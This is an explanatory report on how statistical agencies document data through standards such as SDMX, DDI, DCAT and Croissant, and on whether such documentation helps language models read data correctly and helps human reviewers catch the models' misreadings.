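# Machine-legible data documentation as a basis for AI assistance and human oversight

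## Why a model and its reviewer both need to know what the data mean

Data documentation is the written material that accompanies a dataset and explains what its values mean. Statisticians call the information in it metadata, which includes what each value measures, in what unit, for whom and when, and how it was collected. Statistical agencies and survey archives have long written this material for human readers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use it too, because people ask them questions that only a table or a database can answer. Documentation is machine-legible when it is structured and worded so that a language model can find it and apply it to the data it describes.

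Machine-legible documentation might help a model read data correctly, and it might also help a person notice when the model has misread them. Evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the other.

*Metadata explained*, by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), uses the value 17 to show why metadata matter. On its own, the value has no meaning; it could be a street number or a test result. With the description "tobacco smoking start age", the unit "years" and the subject "person", it is the age at which somebody took up smoking. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, defines metadata in *Glossary:Metadata* (2021) as the information people need in order to use and interpret statistics.

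### One number in one table

Published statistics are usually no more self-explanatory than a bare 17, though they look it. On 6 November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026). One cell holds the number 165, in the row labeled "Total nonfarm" and the column labeled "Oct. 2026(p)". To use the number, a reader needs at least the following.

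| What the reader needs | For the cell holding 165 |
|---|---|
| Concept | The change in the number of jobs since September; a person with two payroll jobs counts twice |
| Unit | Thousands |
| Population | Nonfarm payroll jobs, which excludes farm workers, the unincorporated self-employed, unpaid family workers and private household workers |
| Period | The pay period that includes the 12th of the month, with seasonal adjustment |
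| Source | A monthly survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies |
| Revision status | Preliminary, because returns for the latest two months are incomplete |

Several of these are easy to get wrong. The same column also holds percentages, hours, dollars and index numbers. The label "Total nonfarm" appears twice, and the second time the October figure is 137, the average monthly change over three months. A program that looked up the row by its name alone could return either figure.

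The source matters because a survey of a sample has a margin of error. The bureau puts it at about 122,000 jobs either way, at 90 percent confidence, so the October gain plausibly lies anywhere between 43,000 and 287,000. The bureau also revises its estimates. Four weeks later, in the December edition of *The Employment Situation* (2026), it lowered the October gain from 165,000 to 144,000. It raised the September gain from 29,000 to 60,000 in November, then cut it to 3,000 in December, so anyone who quoted the November figure was out of date a month later.

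Even an empty cell needs explaining. The November release has a dash for the October 2025 unemployment rate. The dash marks a missing value, not a zero. The bureau never collected the household data for that month because the federal government had shut down. Its payroll table, which draws on the survey of employers, does have a figure for October, a loss of 140,000 jobs.

How much of this a person needs depends on how they will use the number. In *Metainformation System of the Hungarian Central Statistical Office*, Baracza, Ercsey and Ábry take the sentence "industrial production decreased by 3.2 percent", which already names its subject and unit, and list eleven more things a user might have to know, from the comparison period to the treatment of firms that did not reply. They also concede that a member of the public who wants the inflation rate has no interest in how statisticians calculate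 it, whereas an economist may need to know.

Survey files are harder to read than published tables because their columns often have names like Q7 and their answers are numeric codes. A codebook, also called a data dictionary, lists a dataset's variables and explains what each variable and code means. According to *What is a codebook?* from the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), it also covers codes for missing answers, such as 9 for "missing data". Suppose a survey asks on how many days last week people drank alcohol. Ninety people answer, with an average of 2.0 days, and ten do not answer and get the code 9. Someone who averages the column without the codebook will count each 9 as nine days and get 2.7 days, which is wrong but looks plausible.

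### What a language model does with a data question

A language model can answer a data question from memory, from a document, or by computing the answer from the data. An answer from memory comes from patterns learned in training, so it cannot reflect revisions published after training ended. *ConDABench* (2025), a paper on language models as data analysts, notes that a model may also attach a real statistic to the wrong year. A model that can search may find the release itself, but it may just as easily find an outdated edition, such as November's when December's is already out.

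The remaining route is to write a request and have a computer run it. The request may be a database query, a short program that works through a file, or a call to an API (application programming interface), a fixed way for one program to request data from another. The computer handles the arithmetic but not the meaning, because somebody still has to choose the dataset, the rows, the column and the definition. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes these choices as commitments about source, scope, the meaning of fields and the statistical definition. Every query involves these choices. If a user asks how many people found work without saying which of the bureau's two surveys to use, the model will use one of them anyway.

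When a model has no information that settles such a choice, it tends to guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes this partly to how developers grade models. If only correct answers earn points, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while one that answers "I don't know" is certain to score nothing. A guess about what a column means is much more likely to be right, since there may be only two or three plausible readings. That strengthens the incentive to guess and makes the guesses harder to spot, because many of them are right.

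Explicit context is documentation given to the model when it does a task, as opposed to what the model remembers from training or guesses. A codebook on an agency's website becomes explicit context only when a person or program gives it to the model. This may make little difference for a famous series such as payroll employment, because its definition probably appeared many times in the model's training data. But the model can't have learned from training what column Q7 means in a file it has never seen.

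### Accepting an answer without redoing the work

In ordinary office work, human oversight means that an editor or a civil servant receives a number from a model and has to decide whether to use it. If they redo the analysis, the model has saved them little work. *ConDABench* describes the same problem with having to double-check every factual claim. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, also observe that the answer often goes to someone who cannot reconstruct the query, such as a compliance reviewer or a subject expert who does not write database code.

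Such a person needs a check that takes less effort than the original work but reveals more than a glance at the answer. Other fields call this an audit. *Audit*, an entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), reproduces the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an audit as a documented process of obtaining evidence and evaluating it against criteria. A companion entry, *Audit evidence*, requires that evidence to be verifiable. To audit a model's answer, a person uses records, not the answer alone, to check what the model did and how it interpreted the data. The evidence is the request the model sent, including its dataset, filters and codes, and the documentation can supply the criteria. If the request fetched the payroll series, and the documentation defines that series as a count of jobs, a reviewer who had asked about people can see the mismatch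 without recalculating anything.

Audits are needed to catch errors that are not obvious. A silent error, such as the 2.7 days of drinking, is a wrong result that comes without a warning, a crash or an implausible value. A hidden misinterpretation is a wrong reading of the question or the data that a reviewer cannot detect from the answer. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A model may interpret everything correctly and then lose a year of data when it combines two tables, which is a silent error without a misinterpretation. A misinterpretation can also produce the right number. US unemployment was 4.1 percent in both August and October 2026, so a query that fetches the figure from two months too early gives the correct answer for October. For November, the same query returns 4.2 percent, when the true figure is 4.0. Dutta and Moharir treat a correct answer from a faulty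 computation as a failure because the same computation may give a wrong answer after the next data update.

### Four ways an answer can turn out

Someone might ask how many more people were working in the United States in October 2026 than in September. The bureau's household survey, which counts people, shows an increase of 463,000. A careful answer would mention that this is below the roughly 650,000 the bureau requires before it calls a monthly change in this survey statistically significant. The payroll survey, which counts jobs, shows an increase of 165,000.

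| Case | A possible answer | Position of the person who asked |
|---|---|---|
| Right reading | "463,000 more people, from the household survey" | Can use the figure |
| Wrong reading, stated | "165,000, counting jobs on nonfarm payrolls" | Can see that this counts jobs, if they read closely |
| Wrong reading, hidden | "165,000 more people were in work" | Has no sign that anything is wrong |
| Refusal or question back | "Do you mean people in work or jobs on payrolls?" | Has no figure yet, and has not been misled |

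A misreading is more dangerous when the model does not state how it read the data. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) calls the counterpart in predictive modelling "unflagged misframing": the software runs and produces well-formed output, but it solves a task that nobody intended, and the recipient gets no signal of this. Stating the misreading helps only to the extent that somebody reads the statement and knows what they wanted. An unexplained answer is also a problem when it is correct. A reader given only the correct "463,000" is in the same position as one given only the mistaken "165,000", because both numbers are plausible and neither reader can tell whether the model read the data correctly.

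OpenAI sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, and ranks errors as worse than abstentions. The table above also splits errors by whether the reader can see the misreading, which an accuracy score does not show. Refusals have their own row because they leave the user free to look elsewhere. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) draws the same contrast, noting that later steps can recover from an honest "the data is unavailable" but not from an invented result. Sometimes refusal is the correct response. For example, there is no official US unemployment rate for October 2025, so a model that supplies one has made it up or taken it from another month.

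Still, a model that answered every question with another question would be useless. Stoisser and colleagues propose a rule for when a model should ask. Let *o* be everything the model has been given, including the request and the data, and let *C(o)* be the set of task framings that *o* leaves open. Ideally, the model asks if and only if *C(o)* has more than one member. If we apply this rule to data questions generally, documentation can shrink or enlarge *C(o)*. A definition of Q7 may reduce three possible readings to one. A note that the bureau runs two employment surveys may make a seemingly clear question ambiguous, so a model that has the note should ask when a model without it would not.

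### One document, two claims

The idea that a model and its reviewer could both rely on the same documentation combines two claims. The accuracy claim is that documentation helps the model interpret the data correctly and so give better answers. The detection claim is that the reviewer can check the model's interpretation against the documentation, which makes wrong answers easier to catch.

The accuracy claim is central to US statistical agencies' plans. In *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data*, a paper from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) want agencies to attach metadata and context to their APIs so that AI systems find the appropriate data and use them correctly. The detection claim is older. The Australian Bureau of Statistics says metadata are important because they let users make an informed judgement about whether data suit a purpose,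 and a reviewer of a model's answer makes a similar judgement. Combining the two claims is attractive because the same documentation serves both the model and the reviewer. Once an agency has written down that payroll figures count jobs, the model can apply that definition and the reviewer can check the model's answer against it. Neither has to rely on the other's memory, and both can consult the definition when they disagree.

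But documentation that makes a model's answers more accurate does not by itself help people detect its errors. Suppose the agency adds that one line, and the model receives it, switches from the payroll survey to the household survey, and replies "463,000". The answer is better, but the reader still has only a number and could not have told it from the wrong one. To check how the model interpreted the data, they would need the documentation, a record of what the model did, and enough time and interest to compare the two, none of which the better answer provides.

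The added line can also help the reviewer without helping the model. If the model had already learned in training that payroll figures count jobs, its answers will not change, but the line may still inform a reviewer who did not know. A single text may not suit both readers, however. In *Metadata and Standards* (2022), the National Academies classify prose metadata in a PDF as readable only by humans, and describe RDF, a common format for linking data on the web, as designed for machines and requiring extra software before people can read it. Language models handle prose far better than the software the Academies had in mind, so machines can now use more of the text written for people, but this does not help a person faced with forty pages of variable definitions.

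AI assistance and human oversight can even work against each other. Reviewers who see mostly correct answers may check less carefully, so errors become rarer but a larger share of them goes unnoticed. And if the documentation is wrong, a model that follows it and a reviewer who checks against it will agree on a wrong answer.

The claims therefore need different tests. To test the accuracy claim, researchers can give a model the same questions with and without documentation and count the correct answers. To test the detection claim, they have to show people both correct and wrong answers, with and without the documentation and the record of the model's work, and count how many wrong answers people catch and how many correct ones they reject. The first test can't establish the detection claim because it involves no reviewers.

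## How statistical agencies document data, and what they are changing for AI

Statistical agencies have had rules about documentation for decades, and those rules were written for human readers. The best known are the United Nations' Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics. Under principle 3, agencies should explain their sources, methods and procedures so that people can interpret the data correctly. The World Bank's *Fostering AI-Readiness and Responsible Redistribution of Official Statistics* (2025) notes that principle 4 entitles agencies to comment when others misinterpret or misuse their figures. The drafters did not have to consider software that chooses a data series for a user, or the records a person would need to check that choice.

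Agencies are now adapting their documentation for language models, but much of the work they describe as preparation for AI is still advice, commitments or plans. Most of the standards they use predate language models.

### What agencies write down

Structural metadata are the facts a person or program needs to identify and read a value, such as dimensions, units and lists of codes. Reference metadata describe how the agency produced the data and how good they are. In the US jobs report, the note that the figures are in thousands is structural, while the sample size, margin of error and revision policy are reference metadata. The National Academies use "structural metadata" differently, for information about how the parts of something fit together, such as the order of pages in a chapter.

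A user can have all the structural metadata for a series and still misread it. The World Bank gives the example of Chad's exchange rate, which peaks in 1994. The peak reflects a 50 percent devaluation of the CFA franc, Chad's currency, but a user who knew only the currency, unit and dates could mistake it for a data error. The Bank wants producers to attach such explanations to the series or to the individual cell.

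The National Academies call metadata passive when they exist as prose in a document, and active when a computer system takes them as input or produces them as output. A survey might code marital status as s, m, sp, d or w, for single, married, separated, divorced or widowed. This list is passive in a printed manual, but it becomes active when software reads it from a database to build the answer options on the interviewer's screen or to flag records with any other code.

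Errors in active metadata are more likely to be noticed, because they usually make something stop working, while an outdated sentence in a manual can go unnoticed for years. Language models blur the distinction between active metadata and manuals, since a model that reads a manual and then writes a query is controlling a computer based on prose that no program has checked.

### SDMX: one exchange-rate series taken apart

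The main standard for aggregate statistics, such as monthly exchange rates or national unemployment figures, is SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange). A group of seven international institutions, including Eurostat, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, published the first version in 2004. Countries use it, for example, to report national indicators to the IMF.

An agency that publishes in SDMX first writes a data structure definition. The definition lists the dimensions, which identify a series, and the attributes, which only describe it. Each dimension other than time has a code list of permitted values.

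The European Central Bank (ECB) gives the example of the figure 1.2953, which means little until the reader learns that it is the exchange rate of the US dollar against the euro on 23 November 2006. A sample request in the ECB's *Useful tips* for programmers fetches the monthly series for the same two currencies. The key M.USD.EUR.SP00.A identifies the series by joining five codes in a fixed order.

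| Code | Dimension | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| M | Frequency | Monthly; D would be daily and A annual |
| USD | Currency | US dollar |
| EUR | Currency denominator | Euro, the base currency, so the values are dollars per euro |
| SP00 | Exchange rate type | Spot rate |
| A | Series variation | Average for the period; E would be the rate at the end of the period |

Each observation in the series has its own date, so the date is not part of the key. The attributes add the unit, the number of decimals, a flag for whether a value is normal, estimated or forecast, and a multiplier for figures in thousands or millions. In the jobs report, the multiplier would show that 165 means 165 thousand.

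The denominator shows whether the rate is in dollars per euro or euros per dollar. At 1.2953 dollars per euro, a dollar was worth about 0.77 euros. A model that read the figure as euros per dollar would overstate the dollar's value by about two thirds.

The key is exact, but nobody can read it without the code lists. The letter A means "annual" in the first position, "average" in the last, and "normal" as an observation's status flag. A program can use the code lists to reject invalid codes, but not valid codes chosen by mistake. If a model needs monthly averages but requests M.USD.EUR.SP00.E, the request is valid and returns month-end rates. To spot the mistake, a person needs to see the key and have the code list, because the month-end rates look just as plausible as the averages.

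The data structure definition is also a good example of active metadata. In the ECB's tutorial, the publisher uses a free tool to turn the definition into validation rules, then checks the data file against those rules before putting it online. The check catches a missing attribute or an impossible code, but it would not catch a wrong exchange rate.

### DDI: one survey variable in two forms

A survey file has a row for each respondent, so its documentation has to cover questions and answers as well as dimensions. A consortium run from the University of Michigan maintains the usual standard, DDI (Data Documentation Initiative). The simpler version, DDI Codebook, describes a single study. The World Bank uses it in its Microdata Library, a catalogue of more than 10,000 survey datasets. DDI Lifecycle is for repeated surveys and lets agencies define a question or variable once and use it in every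 round.

*AI-ready metadata with DDI and ISO/PAS 25955*, by Colectica, a company that sells DDI software, describes an invented variable called HHINCBAND. The right-hand column below follows Colectica's example, and the middle column illustrates how a PDF codebook might print the same variable.

| | PDF codebook (illustrative) | Structured record |
|---|---|---|
| Label | HHINCBAND Household income | Annual gross household income band |
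| Question text | In the questionnaire, a separate PDF | "Which band includes your household's total income before tax during 2025?" |
| Universe (who the variable covers) | In the survey's introduction, 60 pages earlier | Households in private dwellings in the study area |
| Code list | 3 = 50,000–99,999 | Ordered categories; 3 means at least USD 50,000 but less than USD 100,000 |
| Missing-value codes | –9 = Refused, as one more line in the list | –9, recorded as a refusal and kept apart from the measured values |
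| Version | A date on the cover | Identifier and version of the question in the 2026 survey |

A careful PDF could contain everything in the right-hand column, and a current language model could read it. But with a structured record, software can fetch the entry for HHINCBAND without the other pages and exclude every –9 automatically. The record also keeps the details together, so anyone who finds the label also finds "gross" and "before tax".

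DDI Lifecycle goes further and splits a variable into three layers. A conceptual variable links an idea (here, income before tax) to a population (households). A represented variable adds the form of the answer, here income bands. The variable itself is the column in a particular file. If another survey asks the same households for an exact amount, the two columns share a conceptual variable but not a represented one. The documentation then shows an analyst or a model that the surveys measure the same thing and that the columns need converting before anyone compares them.

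Colectica says such records make AI tools more accurate by giving them evidence to work with, and make errors easier to detect by giving researchers a way to check the answers. It recommends that any AI application keep the identifier and version of each record it used, so that a reviewer can return to the same text later. The advice is sensible, but Colectica is a vendor and reports no test of whether reviewers catch more errors.

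The Bureau of Labor Statistics used DDI Lifecycle to document its Consumer Expenditure Survey, which measures household spending. The survey consists of a weekly diary and a quarterly interview, which collect some of the same data in different ways, and the bureau changes the survey in even-numbered years. The public data files come with about 120 pages of documentation, which the National Academies considered too little to explain all this systematically. By 2022 the bureau had built a system that links each variable to the question behind it and each question to its variables.

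The bureau built that system for its own analysts first. The planned public version has to leave out some details of how the bureau processes the answers, because outsiders could work backwards from certain algorithms to confidential information. Outside reviewers will therefore have less documentation than the agency's staff, whatever its format.

### DCAT and Croissant: finding a dataset and loading it

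The World Wide Web Consortium maintains DCAT (Data Catalog Vocabulary) for finding data across a whole government, which is not the main purpose of SDMX or DDI. A DCAT entry records facts about a dataset as a whole, such as its publisher, keywords, license, time coverage and date of last change. US federal agencies use a national version called DCAT-US.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025) points out that DCAT does not describe the variables inside a dataset. It can only link to a separate data dictionary. An agency can therefore have a complete catalogue entry for a file whose columns nobody has explained. DCAT might help a model find a payroll file, but the model would need another document to determine that the file counts jobs.

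Croissant comes from machine learning, where developers need to load large numbers of datasets without writing new code for each. MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, released it in early 2024. It extends schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their content to search engines, and records which files a dataset contains, how they are structured and what the fields mean. By January 2025 it described 400,000 datasets on Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, three platforms for sharing machine-learning data. Commerce suggests that its bureaus consider Croissant for data that developers use to train models, but concedes that the format does not correspond directly to the new version of DCAT-US. A bureau that uses both may have to maintain two descriptions of the same file.

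Shared standards save a lot of work when agencies exchange data. The National Academies calculate that without a common standard, the 13 principal statistical agencies in the United States would need 78 translations, one for each pair (13 × 12 / 2). With a common standard, each agency only has to translate between its own system and the standard.

Adoption has been slow despite the saving. When staff create a new category, they usually record its definition in a Word or Excel file, and moving it into a proper metadata system years later takes time and money. The National Academies also mention a less technical obstacle: reorganizing old metadata can expose past mistakes and inconsistencies. Even when an agency adopts a standard, the standard only provides the fields and doesn't ensure that the entries are accurate. An agency can enter "all persons" under "universe" and still conform, even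 if the survey left out everyone in prisons and care homes.

### From machine-readable to machine-understandable

US law already requires federal agencies to publish open data in machine-readable formats. A plain table with a column called Q7 is machine-readable as the term is usually understood, because a program can open the file and find the column. Officials now say that data should also be "machine-understandable", meaning they come with enough context for an AI system to interpret them. This is much harder to verify than whether a program can open a file, because whether a model interprets the data correctly depends on the model and the question.

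The Commerce Department's guidance of 16 January 2025 is the most detailed American account of what agencies should change for AI. The department includes the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and publishes more than 150,000 open datasets. It advises against AI systems that take statistics straight from their training data, and prefers systems that retrieve current figures. Much of the guidance covers what those systems should find when they retrieve data.

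For each dataset, Commerce recommends a data dictionary, a statement of intended use and known limitations, and a history of where the data came from. If a property of the dataset is unknown, the publisher should write "null" rather than drop the field, because a missing field is ambiguous. For each variable, Commerce recommends recording margins of error, how the variable depends on others, and why values are missing. Recording the reason would distinguish a figure that an agency never collected, such as the US unemployment rate for October 2025, from one that it lost through an error. Bureaus should also update the documentation with every release, list what changed, and have their APIs return metadata along with the data. They should not use PDFs for documentation, because programs have trouble reading the layout, and text recognition introduces errors.

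The Commerce Department's two stated objectives for these recommendations are to make AI answers more accurate and to give official sources higher priority than unofficial ones. It does not list helping people catch wrong answers as a separate objective, although some of the recommendations would help with that. The clearest example is the persistent identifier, a permanent reference to one version of a dataset, which the department calls vital for verifying AI output. A reviewer who has the identifier can open the version the model used, even after the dataset has been revised.

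Commerce admits that the first version of its guidance has no metrics or checklists, so neither bureaus nor outsiders have an agreed way to verify that a bureau has followed it. The department says that when it began this work, its data was "largely siloed by bureau" and its metadata was inconsistent.

Four months later, in their paper for the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, Hoppe and colleagues welcomed the guidance but warned against reading it too narrowly. They wrote that an agency could take "AI-ready" to mean only that data should be in a convenient format for machines, which would ignore what the data mean. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could convert its jobs table into JSON, a simple text format that programs handle easily. If the file contained just "Total nonfarm: 165", a program could read it, but a model would still have to infer the unit, the month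 and whether the figure was a level or a change.

Hoppe and colleagues wanted agencies to find out by experiment which improvements help. They proposed the following steps:

1. Ask a range of AI chatbots for facts such as the latest unemployment rate, and record which answers are right, where they came from and what probably caused the errors.
2. Choose one or two important data products and improve their metadata and APIs, for instance by returning the description, unit and date of last update with every value.
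3. Assess the results afterwards, share them with other agencies and repeat the cycle.

The World Bank had already tried the first step on a small scale. On 28 February 2025 it asked several AI tools for the youth unemployment rates of Indonesia and Thailand. Its database listed 13.1 percent for Indonesia and 4.5 percent for Thailand, both for 2023. Google's AI search gave three different answers to the same question within 15 minutes, without naming a year. One of them put Indonesia at 16.3 percent and credited the World Bank, whose database contained no such figure. Perplexity took its Thai figure from a newspaper article. These are single examples from tools that companies have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how often current models go wrong, but they illustrate what a baseline would record.

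Before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret because companies often update their chatbots. If answers about unemployment improve after an agency rewrites its metadata, the cause could be the metadata or a newer model. Agencies could separate the two effects by leaving some comparable data products unchanged, or by giving one fixed model both the old and the new documentation. Either method would show only whether answers had become more accurate. The proposal does not include an experiment to test whether people can spot wrong answers.

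The World Bank doubted that users would check AI answers. AI companies tell users to check important information, but they also sell their tools to people without technical training as a way to get answers from data. The Bank called this a contradiction, since the people who most need the tool are the least able to check it, and concluded that developers should be responsible for quality. This criticism is reasonable when the only safeguard is a disclaimer at the bottom of a chat window, but it is less convincing for an analyst or editor who can compare the model's request with the code list.

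### Adopted, recommended and planned

Official statisticians already use SDMX, DDI and DCAT on a large scale, although coverage is uneven. A 2026 specification from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO/PAS 25955, sets out the features that the DDI family has in common. The specification concerns data documentation in general, and AI is only one possible use.

Most of the AI-specific work has not reached that stage. In October 2024 the international organizations that produce statistics agreed, through a coordinating committee, to promote a common set of metadata standards to make official data ready for AI. The institutions that sponsor SDMX have since issued a joint statement. In an older copy, they were working together "to build a Global Trusted Data Commons", but in the current version they are "investigating" one, along with MCP servers, which are programs that offer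 data and tools to AI models. The UN Statistical Commission received a report with "initial considerations" on AI readiness for its March 2026 meeting.

National and regional bodies are at a similar stage. In September 2026, Korea's Minister of Data and Statistics, Ahn Hyung-jun, promised to give priority to "AI-friendly statistical metadata" because, he said, AI systems often rely on secondary sources when official databases have the figure (Jun, 2026, *Data ministry explores AI-friendly global data standards with OECD, ADB*). The same month, his ministry held a workshop in Seoul on AI and data standards for more than 80 experts from 25 countries. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 14 national statistical offices led by Chile's are working on a practical guide. According to *Readiness of data and metadata for Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the UN's regional economic commission (ECLAC),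 they intend to compare existing standards, recommend one and try it on a basic set of official indicators from one country. That trial could be informative, but the project runs until the end of 2027.

The World Bank has done more practical work. *DECDG AI for Data*, an overview of the Bank's program, lists the use of language models to rewrite indicator names and definitions and to check metadata for gaps. It does not report whether the new definitions led to better answers.

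The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) argued in a July 2026 blog post that a statistic now passes through several pieces of software before it reaches a person, and that the reference period or a revision footnote can get lost on the way. It concluded that statistical offices should look after the whole chain and monitor how AI systems reword their figures after publication. This would considerably extend their job, and no rule currently requires it. Offices do not control whether a chatbot repeats a footnote, and the OECD does not explain how they would get access to chatbots' answers.

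### What agency projects found missing

Attempts to convert existing documentation provide some of the most useful evidence about it. *AI-Ready Data Products to Facilitate Discovery and Use* collects the lessons of one such project. It comes from America's DataHub, a public-private consortium that supports a statistical center in the US National Science Foundation. The project's contractor, BrightQuery, built one tool to score how ready federal data are for AI and another to generate DCAT or Croissant metadata for them.

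Many of the data files given to the second tool did not contain enough information for a complete description. Variable definitions, producers' names and publication dates were often on other web pages or in documentation portals. When the column headings were in a CSV file, the summary on a web page and the methods in a PDF, a person had to check that the software had combined them correctly. BrightQuery does not report how many datasets had this problem or which items were missing most often. It recommends keeping the documentation next to the data or linking the two clearly. This would help people as much as software, because a reviewer who wants to check a model's interpretation of a column has to find the same documentation.

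BrightQuery also found that commercial AI tools struggle with revisions, and concluded that data need at least two dates, one for the period a figure describes and one for when that figure was current. The original and revised US payroll gains for October 2026 cover the same period, so a table with a single date column must either omit one or list both with nothing to tell them apart. A person checking a model's answer of 165,000 would need the second date to know whether the model had misread the table or had correctly read an older edition.

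Several agency websites block automated programs. Agencies may have good reasons, since such programs can overload a site, but the block also keeps out software that reads the documentation. When agencies do not announce changes, tools have to rescan everything, which adds to the load. BrightQuery suggests that agencies give legitimate tools controlled access and publish lists of changes.

Its notes are also cautious about MCP servers, which can make good documentation easier to access but cannot supply a definition that nobody linked to the data. If the definitions stay in a separate PDF, a model may receive the CSV file with only the column headings to explain the data.

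## How models misread data when documentation is missing

A model that receives a CSV file whose only documentation is its column headings has to decide what each column means before it can calculate anything. *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (Helwig, 2026) describes how, in company databases with cryptic column names, models tend to write valid queries that use the wrong column and give answers that show no sign of the error.

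Models also make mistakes when they have good documentation, and most available tests mix these mistakes with those caused by missing documentation. The conclusions a test supports about documentation therefore depend on what information each model had.

### Seven ways to misread a dataset

The examples in this table are invented, apart from the GDP and jobs figures.

| Misreading | Example | What the documentation needs to state |
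|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept | In the last quarter of 1973, UK GDP was 0.4 percent lower than a quarter earlier but about 3.7 percent higher than a year earlier. A model reports one as the other. | Which periods the growth rate compares |
| Wrong unit or price basis | Pay rises 5 percent and prices rise 3 percent. A model reports that workers can buy 5 percent more, when the true figure is about 2. | Whether the amounts allow for inflation |
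| Wrong population | A survey covers private households. A model applies its results to everyone, including people in prisons and care homes. | Whom the data cover |
| Missing-value code taken as a number | The code 99 for "age not given" enters the average as an age. | What each special code means |
| Survey weights ignored | A survey interviews 100 rural and 100 urban adults, but only one adult in ten is rural. Internet use is 60 percent among the rural group and 90 percent among the urban one. The plain average is 75 percent; the correct estimate is 87. | Which column holds the weights and when to use it |
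| Changed categories | Code 3 means "self-employed" in 2022 and "part-time employee" in 2024. A model reports a jump in self-employment. | The code list for each year |
| Outdated release | A model reports that the US gained 165,000 jobs in October 2026, after the December revision to 144,000. | The date of the release and what replaced it |

A survey weight is the number of people in the population that one respondent represents. In the internet example, each urban respondent represents nine times as many people as each rural one, so the urban answers have to count for more.

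Dutta and Moharir give similar examples from ordinary office work. A model may report total revenue when the decision depends on revenue per customer, or select patients by date of visit when the question was about date of diagnosis. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) mentions totals that add amounts in different currencies without converting them. In all these cases the numbers are valid, so nothing causes the program to stop.

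People make the same mistakes. Oh (2026) reports in *Survey-aware Machine Learning* that researchers who train models on a large US health survey often ignore the survey weights, even though the documentation is public. Data can therefore be misread because nobody checked the documentation, as well as because a definition is missing.

### A weekly-pay column with one missing answer

Suppose a survey asks five people about their weekly pay, and the file contains 400, 500, 600, −1 and 500, where −1 means "not stated". A program that averages the whole column divides 1,999 by 5 and gets 399.8. The right calculation leaves out the −1 and divides 2,000 by 4, which gives 500. Both results are plausible weekly wages, and the code runs without a warning either way.

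The error grows with the share of missing answers. If *p* is that share, *c* the code for a missing answer and *m* the mean of the real answers, the naive mean is (1 − *p*)*m* + *pc*, which is too low by *p*(*m* − *c*). Here the error is 0.2 × 501, or 100.2. If only one answer in fifty were missing, the naive mean would be about 490 instead of 500, a smaller error but much harder to notice. The median would be 500 with or without the −1, so the same misreading can distort the mean without changing the median.

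A careful analyst might see that the lowest value in a pay column is −1, realize that nobody earns −1 a week, and drop it, but this check doesn't work for every column. *Reading the Data Back* (Kulikowski, 2026) uses data from a study of hate crimes in India, in which one column holds the difference between two counts. In that column, −1 is a real result, but the profiling software's rule for spotting missing values would have removed it.

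Even in the pay column, dropping the −1 is right only because of what −1 means. If the file held the same numbers but −1 meant "has no paid work", the correct average earnings across all five people would be 2,000 / 5 = 400, almost exactly the naive result.

Software can easily find an empty cell, but a code such as −1 that stands for a missing value looks like data. Bhadauria and colleagues call such codes "disguised missing values", and *SleuthBench* (2026), a test of how models analyze tables, notes that metadata often fail to identify them.

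Models that check their own work may check the wrong thing. In one case from *TrustDABench* (2026), the model GLM-5.2 was given carbon dioxide readings that included two conflicting values for the same moment. It detected the duplicate but still ran its calculation on all 856 rows, because every value was numeric and none was missing. The pay column would also pass those checks. Yan and colleagues also found silent errors in the work of an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps, even though it repeatedly verified its own analysis.

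Models may still answer incorrectly when they are told which values are bad. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 154 questions about tables with errors. In one version, they marked every relevant error and told the model to correct the value if the table supported a correction, and otherwise to exclude the row. In another, they repaired the errors themselves. When the models could run code, their accuracy was 39 to 59 percentage points higher on the repaired tables than on the marked ones. Marking alone made a small and statistically uncertain difference compared with the original tables.

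Part of the gap may come from the markers, since wrapping a number in text makes it harder for a program to use. Still, the result suggests that a codebook should list −1 as a special value and also explain what it means and how to treat it in a calculation.

### Errors that only a cell-by-cell comparison revealed

Researchers who use long-running surveys spend much of their time merging files from different years, reconciling codes and deciding how to treat missing answers. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do this preparation for Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32.

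The team chose eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because privacy rules often forbid researchers from sending personal data to an outside company. The 20 tasks required 102 variables in total. For each task, a model received detailed instructions, the data files, and metadata with the variables' names, labels and codes. It wrote a program, ran it and corrected it if it failed. The team ran every task three times and compared the resulting files, cell by cell, with a dataset that experienced researchers had prepared. A categorical variable counted as correct if at least 95 percent of its cells matched.

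The best model, Gemma 4 31B, got 85.9 percent of the variables right. Ministral 3 14B got 52.6 percent, the lowest score among the seven models that produced usable output. It still created 95.4 percent of the variables, so its files looked almost complete.

Ministral's errors were silent. Its programs ran without warnings and its variables looked well formed. But for income at age 32 it had labeled a set of missing answers "1" instead of "−1", which turned them into real values. The team then used the files for some simple regressions, which estimate how one variable differs with another:

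| Estimated difference in income at age 32 | Correct data | Ministral's data |
|---|---|---|
| People in paid work at 19, compared with others | −£38.64 | +£10.60 |
| White compared with Black African participants | about £54 | about £165 |

A reader would have had no reason to doubt either version. Normal users also could not make the comparison that exposed Ministral's errors, because anyone who had the correct dataset would not need the model to produce it. Gemma's files, by contrast, gave the same estimates as the correct data in all six regressions.

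Even for Gemma, the best model, missing-value codes explained more than half of the failures, although it had the code lists. Leaving missing values out of the comparison raised the share of its variables that were correct from 86.2 to 94.4 percent.

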